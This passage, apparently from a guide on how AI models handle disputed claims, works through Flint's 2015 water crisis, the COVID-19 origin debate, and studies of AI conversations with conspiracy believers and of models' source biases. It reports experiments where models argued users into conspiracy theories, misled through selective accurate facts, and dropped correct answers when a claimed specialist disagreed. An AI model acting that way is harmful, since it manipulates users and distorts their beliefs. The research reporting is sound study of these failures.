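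Biddle and Leuschner can correctly reply that they offered sufficient conditions and never claimed to cover every case. But a test that misses HIV denial is of limited use for preventing a repeat of it. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* proposes asking instead whether somebody has produced skewed research and spread it effectively.

Miller tries to repair the account by asking, among other things, whether accepting the dissent would distribute risks unfairly. He notes that Mbeki's supporters, who thought treatment was poisoning patients, would have said the doctors were imposing the unfair risk. He therefore proposes adopting whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, using his three conditions for a trustworthy consensus. This gives the right answer about HIV, but only after we have judged who is probably right, so the test for harmful dissent can't help an assistant make that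 judgement.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, takes their worry seriously but argues that somebody has to expose manufactured dissent, such as the tobacco industry's.

An assistant can do what Leuschner asks without deciding which dissents are harmful. If documents show that a company paid for a study and chose an insensitive strain of rat, the assistant should tell the user, because this changes the study's likelihood ratio. Without such documents, the assistant needs other evidence before calling a group's dissent manufactured, because that is a claim about motive. Some of the harm that Biddle and Leuschner describe doesn't arise when a model answers the objections. Mann lost weeks to objections that specialists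 had already dealt with, but an assistant can explain what is wrong with the same argument as often as needed and still examine the next one properly.

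## Writing the answer

An assistant that thinks there is a 6% chance that solvent is causing the rashes still has to tell Noreen so in a few hundred words, which she may read while doing something else. The order of the points, the verbs used for each side and the space given to each account will all affect what she believes.

### What goes in, and in what order

A sensible default is to start with what is established, then explain what the community reports, where it differs from the mainstream account, how confident the assistant is, what would settle the matter and what the user can do now.

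On Noreen's road, it is established that the county tested one of the thirty wells and found no solvent in it. Starting with such facts gives her something to rely on however the dispute ends. The risk is that the assistant will treat every official claim as established. The department's test result is established, but its conclusion that the water is safe is not, because nobody has tested the other 29 wells.

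Next, the answer gives the residents' report in enough detail for them to recognise it: eleven households developed the same rash within a month. Noreen can't tell whether the assistant has considered her evidence unless the answer mentions it, which justifies the extra space and the risk of spreading a false claim. If the assistant writes that residents "claim" things while the department "finds" them, it takes a side without giving a reason. It can instead use "measured" for anyone who took a measurement and "reported" for everyone else.

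The answer should then state where the accounts conflict. The department denies that there is solvent in the water, but it doesn't deny the rashes. Saying so directs Noreen to the evidence that matters. When two accounts differ on a dozen points, though, a full list reads like a cross-examination, so the assistant should include only the differences that could change the user's decision.

OpenAI prefers ordinary words to percentages for expressing confidence. Words are easier to read, but people misinterpret them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what they understood by phrases such as "very likely", which the UN's climate panel defines as at least 90%. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared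 beside the phrase. In five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. False precision is a better objection to using numbers, since Noreen's 6% rests on a guessed starting point. "Unlikely, perhaps one chance in twenty, because most suspected links like this don't hold up" gives her a rough number and a reason she can dispute.

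If the assistant says what evidence would settle the question, the user can check its judgement. But the assistant can also use this to avoid making a judgement, as when an answer ends by calling for more research. It should name a test that could come out either way and explain what each result would mean. If Noreen's own well contains none of the solvents the works uses, they are very unlikely to be causing her son's rash. If it does contain one, she should stop drinking the water, though the cause of the rash would still be uncertain.

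Advice comes last in this order because it depends on everything before it. But a worried user may stop reading after two lines, so if they have to decide something tonight, the advice should come first, in one sentence. Opening with "use bottled water" may suggest that the wells are contaminated, so the sentence should also say that bottled water is a cheap precaution until a test comes back. In a dispute about history, there may be nothing for the user to do, and the assistant can leave the advice out.

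### How much space each view should get

Wikipedia's editors handle this problem with a rule called *due weight*. An article should represent all significant viewpoints that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, not their popularity among editors or the general public. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered a test in 2003. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If only a tiny minority holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia, true or not, except perhaps in a side article.

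This spares volunteers from judging the science themselves, but it means that Wikipedia will include a correct dissenting view only after other publications have recognised it. That delay is acceptable in an encyclopedia, but Noreen can't wait that long. The department is also the only published source about her road, so following the due weight rule would leave out her neighbours' account entirely. The rule works much better for a question that many researchers have studied, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

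Due weight is meant to prevent false balance, which is presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it, although climate scientists largely agreed on the human contribution.

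Experiments show that this kind of coverage misleads readers. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two presented only one side, and the fourth was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

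Giving readers the true numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling whether experts nearly all agreed or were split. A warning may help more. In a trial with 714 Americans, reported in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, John Cook and colleagues (2017) found that a falsely balanced article lowered estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change. This effect largely disappeared when participants first read an explanation of how such articles mislead.

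An assistant asked about vaccines and autism should therefore state the conclusion, explain how strong the evidence is, and then describe the dissenting view and what is wrong with it, rather than give each side a paragraph and a spokesperson. These experiments are less helpful for Noreen because they used questions that many experts had already examined.

The assistant should also base the length of its discussion of an explanation on what the reader needs to know, not on how likely the explanation is. If the residents' explanation has a 6% chance of being right, a strictly proportional 200-word answer would give it 12 words. Noreen asked about that explanation, and she needs more than 12 words to understand why it is unlikely and how to test it. The assistant can state the probability outright.

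### Flint, July 2015

Suppose that on 20 July 2015 a mother in Flint, Michigan, asks an assistant whether the tap water is safe for her baby. Most people now know how the story ended, so a fair test has to use only what was public that day:

- In April 2014 the city, under a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying Detroit's treated water from Lake Huron and began using the Flint River to save money.
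- Residents complained about the water's colour, smell and taste. The city told people to boil it several times that summer because of bacteria, and in October General Motors stopped using it at an engine plant because it corroded parts.
- In January 2015 the city announced that the water had exceeded the federal limit for by-products of disinfection.
- On 9 July a reporter for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan published a memo by Miguel Del Toral, a water specialist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Del Toral wrote that Flint was not treating the water to stop it corroding pipes. At LeeAnne Walters's home, tests had found 104 and then 397 parts per billion of lead. The federal threshold for action is 15.
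- The memo also criticised the official tests. The city told residents to run their taps before collecting a sample, which can wash lead out of the pipes.
- On 13 July Brad Wurfel, spokesman for the state's environment department, said that anyone concerned about lead in Flint's water "can relax", according to Bridge Michigan, a news site that later compiled a timeline.

A dismissive answer might read:

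> Flint's water is safe to drink. The state agency that regulates it has said residents can relax about lead. The reports you may have seen come from a leaked draft that the EPA has not approved. It is natural to worry about your baby, but it is best to rely on official sources.

The description of the memo is accurate, but the answer omits everything in it. It also treats the agency's statement as independent confirmation, when the memo had challenged the tests behind that kind of assurance. A credulous answer would go wrong differently:

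> No, the whole city's water is poisoned, and the state is covering it up to save money. If anyone in your family has a rash or is losing hair, lead is the cause. The water isn't safe to wash in, and you can't trust any test the city offers you.

This answer's advice about drinking water would have protected the baby, and some of its claims proved right, but its reasoning wasn't good. Nothing public on 20 July showed that every home had a problem or that officials were knowingly hiding one. Rashes and hair loss aren't typical signs of lead poisoning, so the answer could have stopped the family looking for another cause. It also tells the mother to distrust tests that could help her.

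A better answer puts the urgent advice first:

> I recommend bottled water for your baby's formula for now, and bottled water or a filter certified to remove lead for everyone else's drinking and cooking. Boiling does not remove lead. Flint switched to river water in April 2014. An EPA specialist's memo, published on 9 July, reports that the city is not treating the water to prevent corrosion, and that one home had 397 parts per billion of lead, compared with a federal threshold for action of 15. The state's environment department says that people can relax about lead. One home can't show how widespread the problem is, but untreated river water could affect any house with lead in its plumbing, and the memo explains why official tests may miss it. There is a serious chance that other homes are affected. I also recommend asking for a lead test of your own tap. The sample should be the first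 water that comes out after at least six hours without use, without running the tap beforehand. A high result would confirm a problem, while a low one would be reassuring but not conclusive, because lead levels vary from day to day. If your baby has already had formula made with tap water, I'd ask a doctor for a blood lead test.

The mother can act on this answer without deciding whom to believe. Its advice can be firm without certainty because bottled water is a small expense and lead can harm an infant's brain. The answer's weakness is that it gives no number for the "serious chance", but with one well-documented home and disputed official tests, any number would have been mostly guesswork.

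Later tests showed that the problem was widespread. Residents collected samples with kits from Virginia Tech that August and September. Of the first 252 samples, 40% had more than 5 parts per billion of lead, and 10% had 25 or more. The state agency still dismissed the controversy as "near-hysteria", according to *MDEQ Mistakes and Deception Created the Flint Water Crisis* (2015), a commentary on the Virginia Tech team's website. E&E News' *EPA official warned of 'public health disaster'* quotes emails, released later, which show that Del Toral had feared "the whole town" might have much higher lead levels than the official results indicated.

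Blood tests showed harm too. The Flint paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and her colleagues (2016) reported in *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water Crisis* that the share of young children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9% after the switch. The CDC found a smaller rise, from 3.1% to 5%. Both results may understate the effect on formula-fed babies, since doctors usually test children for lead at one or two years old.

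*Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of Flint children under six above the same threshold fell from 5.42% in 2011 to 1.85% in 2019, despite an increase in the summer of 2014. The paper's title raises the possibility that expecting harm caused some of the damage. An assistant should tell a Flint parent that the contamination was real and inexcusable, but shouldn't suggest that it has ruined every child's future.

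Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015. A task force appointed by the governor placed the causes of the crisis "primarily at the feet of the state" and also faulted the state's appointed emergency managers (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, *Final Report*, 2016). Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov Snyder relied on bad information* (2016) quotes the task force's finding that the governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from state agencies despite outside experts' evidence and months of complaints.

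Even the better answer would have missed an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that people catch by inhaling contaminated droplets. It killed 12 people in the area in 2014 and 2015, and officials didn't announce it until January 2016. An assistant can't report what officials haven't disclosed, but it can avoid implying that lead is the only possible problem.

Looking for a specialist inside an institution was one useful step for a resident. Sher (2026), in *Memo Review*, describes how a resident who contacted the EPA's regional office reached Del Toral while state and local officials were still insisting that the water was safe.

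### The origin of COVID-19

Flint's water could be tested, but nobody has been able to settle how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people. Early statements made scientists sound more certain about this than the evidence allowed.

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They wrote that researchers who had analysed the virus's genome "overwhelmingly conclude that this coronavirus originated in wildlife". The genome was good evidence of the virus's ancestry but much weaker evidence of how it reached people. A virus from bats could have infected someone at a market, on a farm or in a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the outbreak began, studied bat coronaviruses, and Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led an organisation that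 had funded research at the institute. The signatories declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure 16 months later.

In March 2020 Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Private messages that became public in 2023 show that Andersen and some of the others took the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously while working on the paper. They say they changed their minds as evidence came in, which is a good reason to do so, but their readers saw little of the doubt. An assistant summarising the literature that spring would probably have reported that scientists had ruled out a laboratory accident, although no one had investigated the laboratory.

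Opinion then became more openly divided. A joint team from WHO and China called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" in March 2021, but WHO's director-general said the idea needed further investigation. Eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* in May that both an accident and natural spread from animals remained viable explanations.

Evidence for natural spread has grown since. *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Worobey et al., 2022) found that the homes of the earliest known patients clustered around that market, including the homes of patients with no known link to it. Other researchers found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in market samples that also contained the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the earliest known cases may not be the first. The case for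 an accident relies on the institute's location, its research and China's refusal to share records. Nobody has shown that the institute had a virus close enough to be the ancestor of the one that caused the pandemic.

| Body | Date | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | 2021 | Natural exposure to an infected animal more likely | Low |
| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory accident more likely | Moderate |
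| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory accident more likely | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
| WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens | June 2025 | Available evidence favours spread from animals; an accident can't be ruled out | Inconclusive without more data |

The intelligence agencies haven't published most of their evidence, so outsiders can't check how well it supports their conclusions. Officials said that the CIA's change of view did not come from new intelligence. The WHO's group was not unanimous: one member resigned and three others had their names removed from its report. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave natural spread an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%.

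Official overstatement now also runs the other way. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. An assistant that had deferred to prominent official or scientific statements would have been too confident of a natural origin in 2020 and of a laboratory leak in 2025. A fairer answer might be:

> Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. The virus descends from bat viruses, and it probably reached people through infected animals, possibly at a market in Wuhan where early cases clustered. In June 2025 a WHO panel judged that the available evidence favoured spread from animals. A laboratory accident is a serious possibility, and the FBI, the CIA and the US Energy Department have each judged it more likely, two of them with low confidence. China has not released early patients' virus sequences or laboratory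 records that could help settle the question. There is no good evidence that anyone released the virus deliberately.

The answer separates an accident from a deliberate release, two ideas that many early articles treated as one theory. It gives the date of the panel's finding so readers can look for anything newer. It leans towards one explanation because calling the two equally likely would be false balance if the surveyed experts are roughly right.

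### Trials of AI dialogue with believers

Psychologists have often doubted that evidence can change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this by asking Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 and then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to talk some of them out of the belief and discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, with the others.

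In the original analysis, discussing the belief with the model reduced it by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, the reduction was still present two months later. A fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims in a sample of the model's messages as true.

*Science*, which published the paper behind these figures, issued an expression of concern after the researchers reported problems with their data and with how they had applied their rules for excluding participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20% of the initial belief.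 The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people:

| What the model did | Average fall in belief (points) |
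|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Argued persuasively, with evidence | 10.9 |
| Informed, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Persuaded without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Argued persuasively over several messages | 14.6 |
| Sent a single tailored message | 11.8 |
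| Discussed an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the facts made much more difference than any other change. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy were not associated with larger drops in belief. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points from the standard conversation, so warmth or length may still help a little. But the results support a short answer that addresses the user's own evidence, and they give the assistant no reason to hide what it thinks.

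Rumours spread fastest just after an event, when facts are scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the other after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses included 472 and 1,042 people respectively, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking with a Google Gemini model reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did in both experiments, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts did.

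In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on stressing how much was still unknown. Stressing the unknowns is reasonable when a rumour has no evidence behind it, but it could weaken belief in a true claim just as easily. A model instructed to debunk would have had plenty of unknowns to stress in Flint in July 2015. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies. Models can also be wrong about recent events, as when Gemini insisted in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

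The same abilities can spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories chosen in the first three experiments as false.

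| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. When instructed to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have released newer models since, so these results can't be used to rank today's assistants. But they show that a change in users' beliefs is a poor measure of an answer's quality, because most of these models could move beliefs in either direction.

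Requiring accurate claims greatly reduced the effect but didn't remove it. GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Someone reviewing an assistant's answer therefore has to check whether the whole answer leaves a true impression, as well as whether each sentence is accurate. Correcting the false claims afterwards worked well. In the first experiment, participants believed the theory 5.8 points less after the correction than they had at the start.

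### Whether to change a believer's mind unasked

Since a short conversation can reduce a false belief for months, a developer might want the assistant to start one whenever a user mentions such a belief. The case is strongest when the belief is dangerous. Someone who thinks that HIV is harmless may stop taking the drugs that keep them alive, and saying nothing because they only asked for a recipe would not show them much respect. A conversation may also work on people who are deeply attached to a belief, since in the 2024 experiments belief fell even among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

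But the trials mostly concerned theories already known to be false. Only 1.2% of participants in 2024 named one that was unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not significantly reduce belief in the true theories, though there were too few cases for a precise estimate. It could recognise MK Ultra because the programme is famous. It could not recognise a true claim about a contaminated well this way if nobody had written about the well.

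Suppose an assistant tried to persuade 1,000 people to each drop a claim, but couldn't tell which of them were right. If 1.2% were right, it would be trying to talk 12 people out of a true claim. If 13% were right, as with the suspected cancer clusters, the number would be 130.

Consent also matters, because the participants in these trials had agreed to take part in research, while Noreen came for help with her water. If she finds the assistant trying to manage her opinions, she may stop giving it information it needs to help her.

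Informing people worked about as well as trying to persuade them, so an assistant loses little by aiming only to inform. It should correct a false belief unasked when the belief affects the answer or puts someone at serious risk. It should make the correction openly and once, give the evidence, and let the user decide. If a father asks for an egg-free cake recipe and says a vaccine caused his son's autism, the assistant can give him the recipe without correcting him. If he asks whether to delay his daughter's vaccines for the same reason, it has to tell him that the evidence is strongly against a link.

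An assistant can often correct a claim while helping with the request. Suppose Noreen asks for a letter telling the county that solvent from a factory has poisoned people on her road. The assistant can write a letter that reports rashes in eleven households, points out that the county has tested only one of thirty wells, and asks it to test the rest. The assistant should tell her that it left out the poisoning claim because nobody has shown it to be true yet, and that the county will find the letter harder to dismiss without that claim.

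## How current models weigh institutions against individuals

An assistant could follow all this advice and still mislead Noreen if its underlying model favours the department for bad reasons. Several recent experiments test for such a bias by keeping a claim the same, changing who makes it or how often it appears, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### A test with invented sources

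Real institutions are hard to test because a model may have read a lot about each one, so Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. They changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts that were about equally plausible. They also invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505 to act as sources.

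They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one fact and had to choose answer A or answer B. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to A, first with no sources and then with a source on each table:

source preference = P(A, sources shown) − P(A, no sources shown)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52% when it sees no sources. If this rises to 70% when a civil registry supports A and a social media account supports B, the model's preference for the registry is 18 percentage points. Subtracting the original 52% removes any leaning the model already had towards A. Models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

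Overall, the models ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to one without, and they favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This ranking may be justified. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that the source of testimony is part of the evidence, unlike the source of a mathematical proof, which a model can check for itself. A civil registry usually knows a stranger's date of birth better than an anonymous account does. But the researchers matched each type of entity with a suitable agency, so the test can't show whether the models were responding to competence or to official status. Schuster and colleagues also caution that lobbyists can capture institutions,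 and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view.

### Repetition beats a second witness

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency's claim against a social media claim and strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift from the original preference (points) | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
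| One copy of the table, naming two accounts | 6.2 | Government |
| Two copies of the table, from the same account | 30.0 | Social media |

Repeating a claim shifted the models by 30 points, while hearing it from a second account shifted them by only 6. Under Bayes' rule, the pattern should be almost the reverse, since only an independent second witness adds evidence. The weak response to a second account is defensible because one person may run both accounts, but the strong response to repetition is not.

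The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better, though the result is for only one small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. The researchers trained it to answer the same way whether a table appeared once or twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When an unsourced claim competed with a government one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

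The forced choice is a bigger limitation, because a good assistant would tell the user that the two tables conflict, but these models could only answer A or B. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13% even with sources shown, and the other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Eleven models kept the same ranking of sources. The test also used only English and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, so an assistant that reasons before answering might do better.

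### Copies in the news

Outside the laboratory, repetition often comes from copying. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the real copies in a labelled sample were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

They then gave four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims:

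| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A model that counted sources correctly would accept three reprints of one story about as often as a single report. None of the four models did this when given a note about the reprinting. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim after receiving it, including the true ones. Such a response would be bad for a dissenting community with one good source, because pointing out that the newspapers had all copied that source could make the model reject the source too.

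Repeating a claim doesn't always make it more persuasive. When the three copies all came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' result for repeats from one account, though the tasks differ, since these models judged one claim instead of choosing between two. Llama 3.2 and phi4 also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

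One remedy is to remove the copies before giving the reports to the model. In simulations, Metales and colleagues found that showing a model only one report from each group of copies reduced its acceptance of widely copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and of true claims by at most 4.2 points. But their text-matching program caught none of the copies reworded by a language model. A check for new names, figures and other details caught 81% to 91% of those, but only 17% of the cases where journalists had separately written up the same source. Neither method helps when several people agree to tell the same lie in their own words.

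Institutions can benefit as much as campaigners when models treat repeated evidence as independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models giving too much weight to separate publications from the same clinical trial. The PACE trial, for example, produced one paper on improvement and another on recovery. An assistant that counted them as two trials would overstate the evidence for graded exercise. Larger models may be somewhat less vulnerable, since *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that their answers changed less than smaller models' answers when evidence was repeated in other words.

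### Whether models notice competence

There is some good evidence that models take a source's area of expertise into account. Khan and colleagues attached different journal names to equivalent research papers. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Similarly, they chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

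This effect was weaker for news. In another test, models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 events. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names. Most models still favoured articles with a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name on them, even when the text came from a right-leaning one.

Models also handled credentials inconsistently. They could treat an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its X handle, so its choice depended partly on the form of the name.

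*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences matter when AI agents search the live web. The study gave 12 models, including several released in 2026, requests for products, hotels and research papers, then compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When an agent selected only one result from a pair, it typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. When the better result came from the preferred site, it chose the worse one only 2% of the time.

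A preferred site could have had better products in ways the researchers didn't measure. To rule this out, they swapped the site names on pairs of results and left the descriptions alone. The same result did better under the preferred name for every model and type of request, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

Models have this preference partly because they use a site's reputation to fill in missing information. When a listing omitted the price, some agents reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Similarly, if a health department's notice omits how many wells it sampled, a model might assume that health departments test thoroughly. If so, giving the model the actual number should weaken that assumption.

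Training can create this kind of preference without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. A good track record is useful evidence when little else is available, but these models kept relying on it when nothing about the products justified doing so.

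### When an expert disagrees

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested what happens when a source contradicts a model that has already seen the evidence. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. The researchers then told the model, without giving reasons, that another assistant disagreed. They either called that assistant a specialist in the field or did not describe it. When it was called a specialist, all five models became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

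Changing an answer is useful only if the model changes enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones it abandons. If *a* is the share of initial answers that are right, *b* the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and *h* the share of right answers that it changes, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

Accuracy therefore rises only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). In a follow-up test where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% of its answers right. It then corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. The corrections raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and the abandoned answers lowered it by 25.4, a net loss of 19.7. To keep its accuracy from falling, the model would have had to be about 11 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, but it was only 2.5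 times as likely.

The specialist label accounted for only part of the problem, because models also changed correct answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed. In the cleanest comparison, where the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave identical arguments, the label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models and by an average of 2.0 points across four newer ones. One of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, hardly changed its answers when a specialist disagreed without giving reasons, and it lost no accuracy.

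*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that four models conformed more to answers labelled as coming from human experts, even when those answers were wrong.

Models respond to information about a source's reliability. When Tang and Lin added that the specialist "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 1.4% of the time instead of 7.8%. But the prompt was the models' only evidence that the specialist might be wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a claimed origin affects how much weight models give to information, even when nothing confirms the claim. The metal-plating works could exploit this by describing its spokesman as a groundwater specialist.

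Authority seems to matter most when the evidence is poor. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) challenged four models' views on 12 health claims, varying the source from an anonymous Reddit user to WHO and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone shifted the models' views further. Some of this may be reasonable, because WHO might know more than it mentions, but its endorsement doesn't strengthen the pilot study itself. The models barely changed their views on clearly false claims, and changed them more on claims that were exaggerated or too absolute. Disputed community accounts often combine true and false claims, so they may be closer to the exaggerated or absolute claims than to the clearly false ones.

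### Who invented the radio?

A model's account of history can also depend on the language of the question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. They used 12 languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. The table shows how often the answers mentioned some of the claimants:

| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Asked in that language | Asked in other languages |
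|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| The Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |

Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that a model mentioned that claimant by about 80%, after adjusting for answer length and other factors. Famous English-speaking inventors gained almost nothing because models mentioned them in nearly every answer anyway. Mentioning a claimant doesn't endorse the claim, and a Russian reader may well want to hear about Popov. But the facts of the dispute are the same in every language, and users have no way of knowing that the answer they get depends on the language they use.

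Most answers acknowledged the dispute. Only 4.6% presented one person as the undisputed inventor, though this rose to 23.6% for insulin, where Frederick Banting usually overshadows the Romanian scientist Nicolae Paulescu. Wording also mattered. When the question was open, 11.2% of answers named a single inventor, compared with 3.1% when the question mentioned two candidates. Users who already know about a rival claim are therefore more likely to get a balanced answer.

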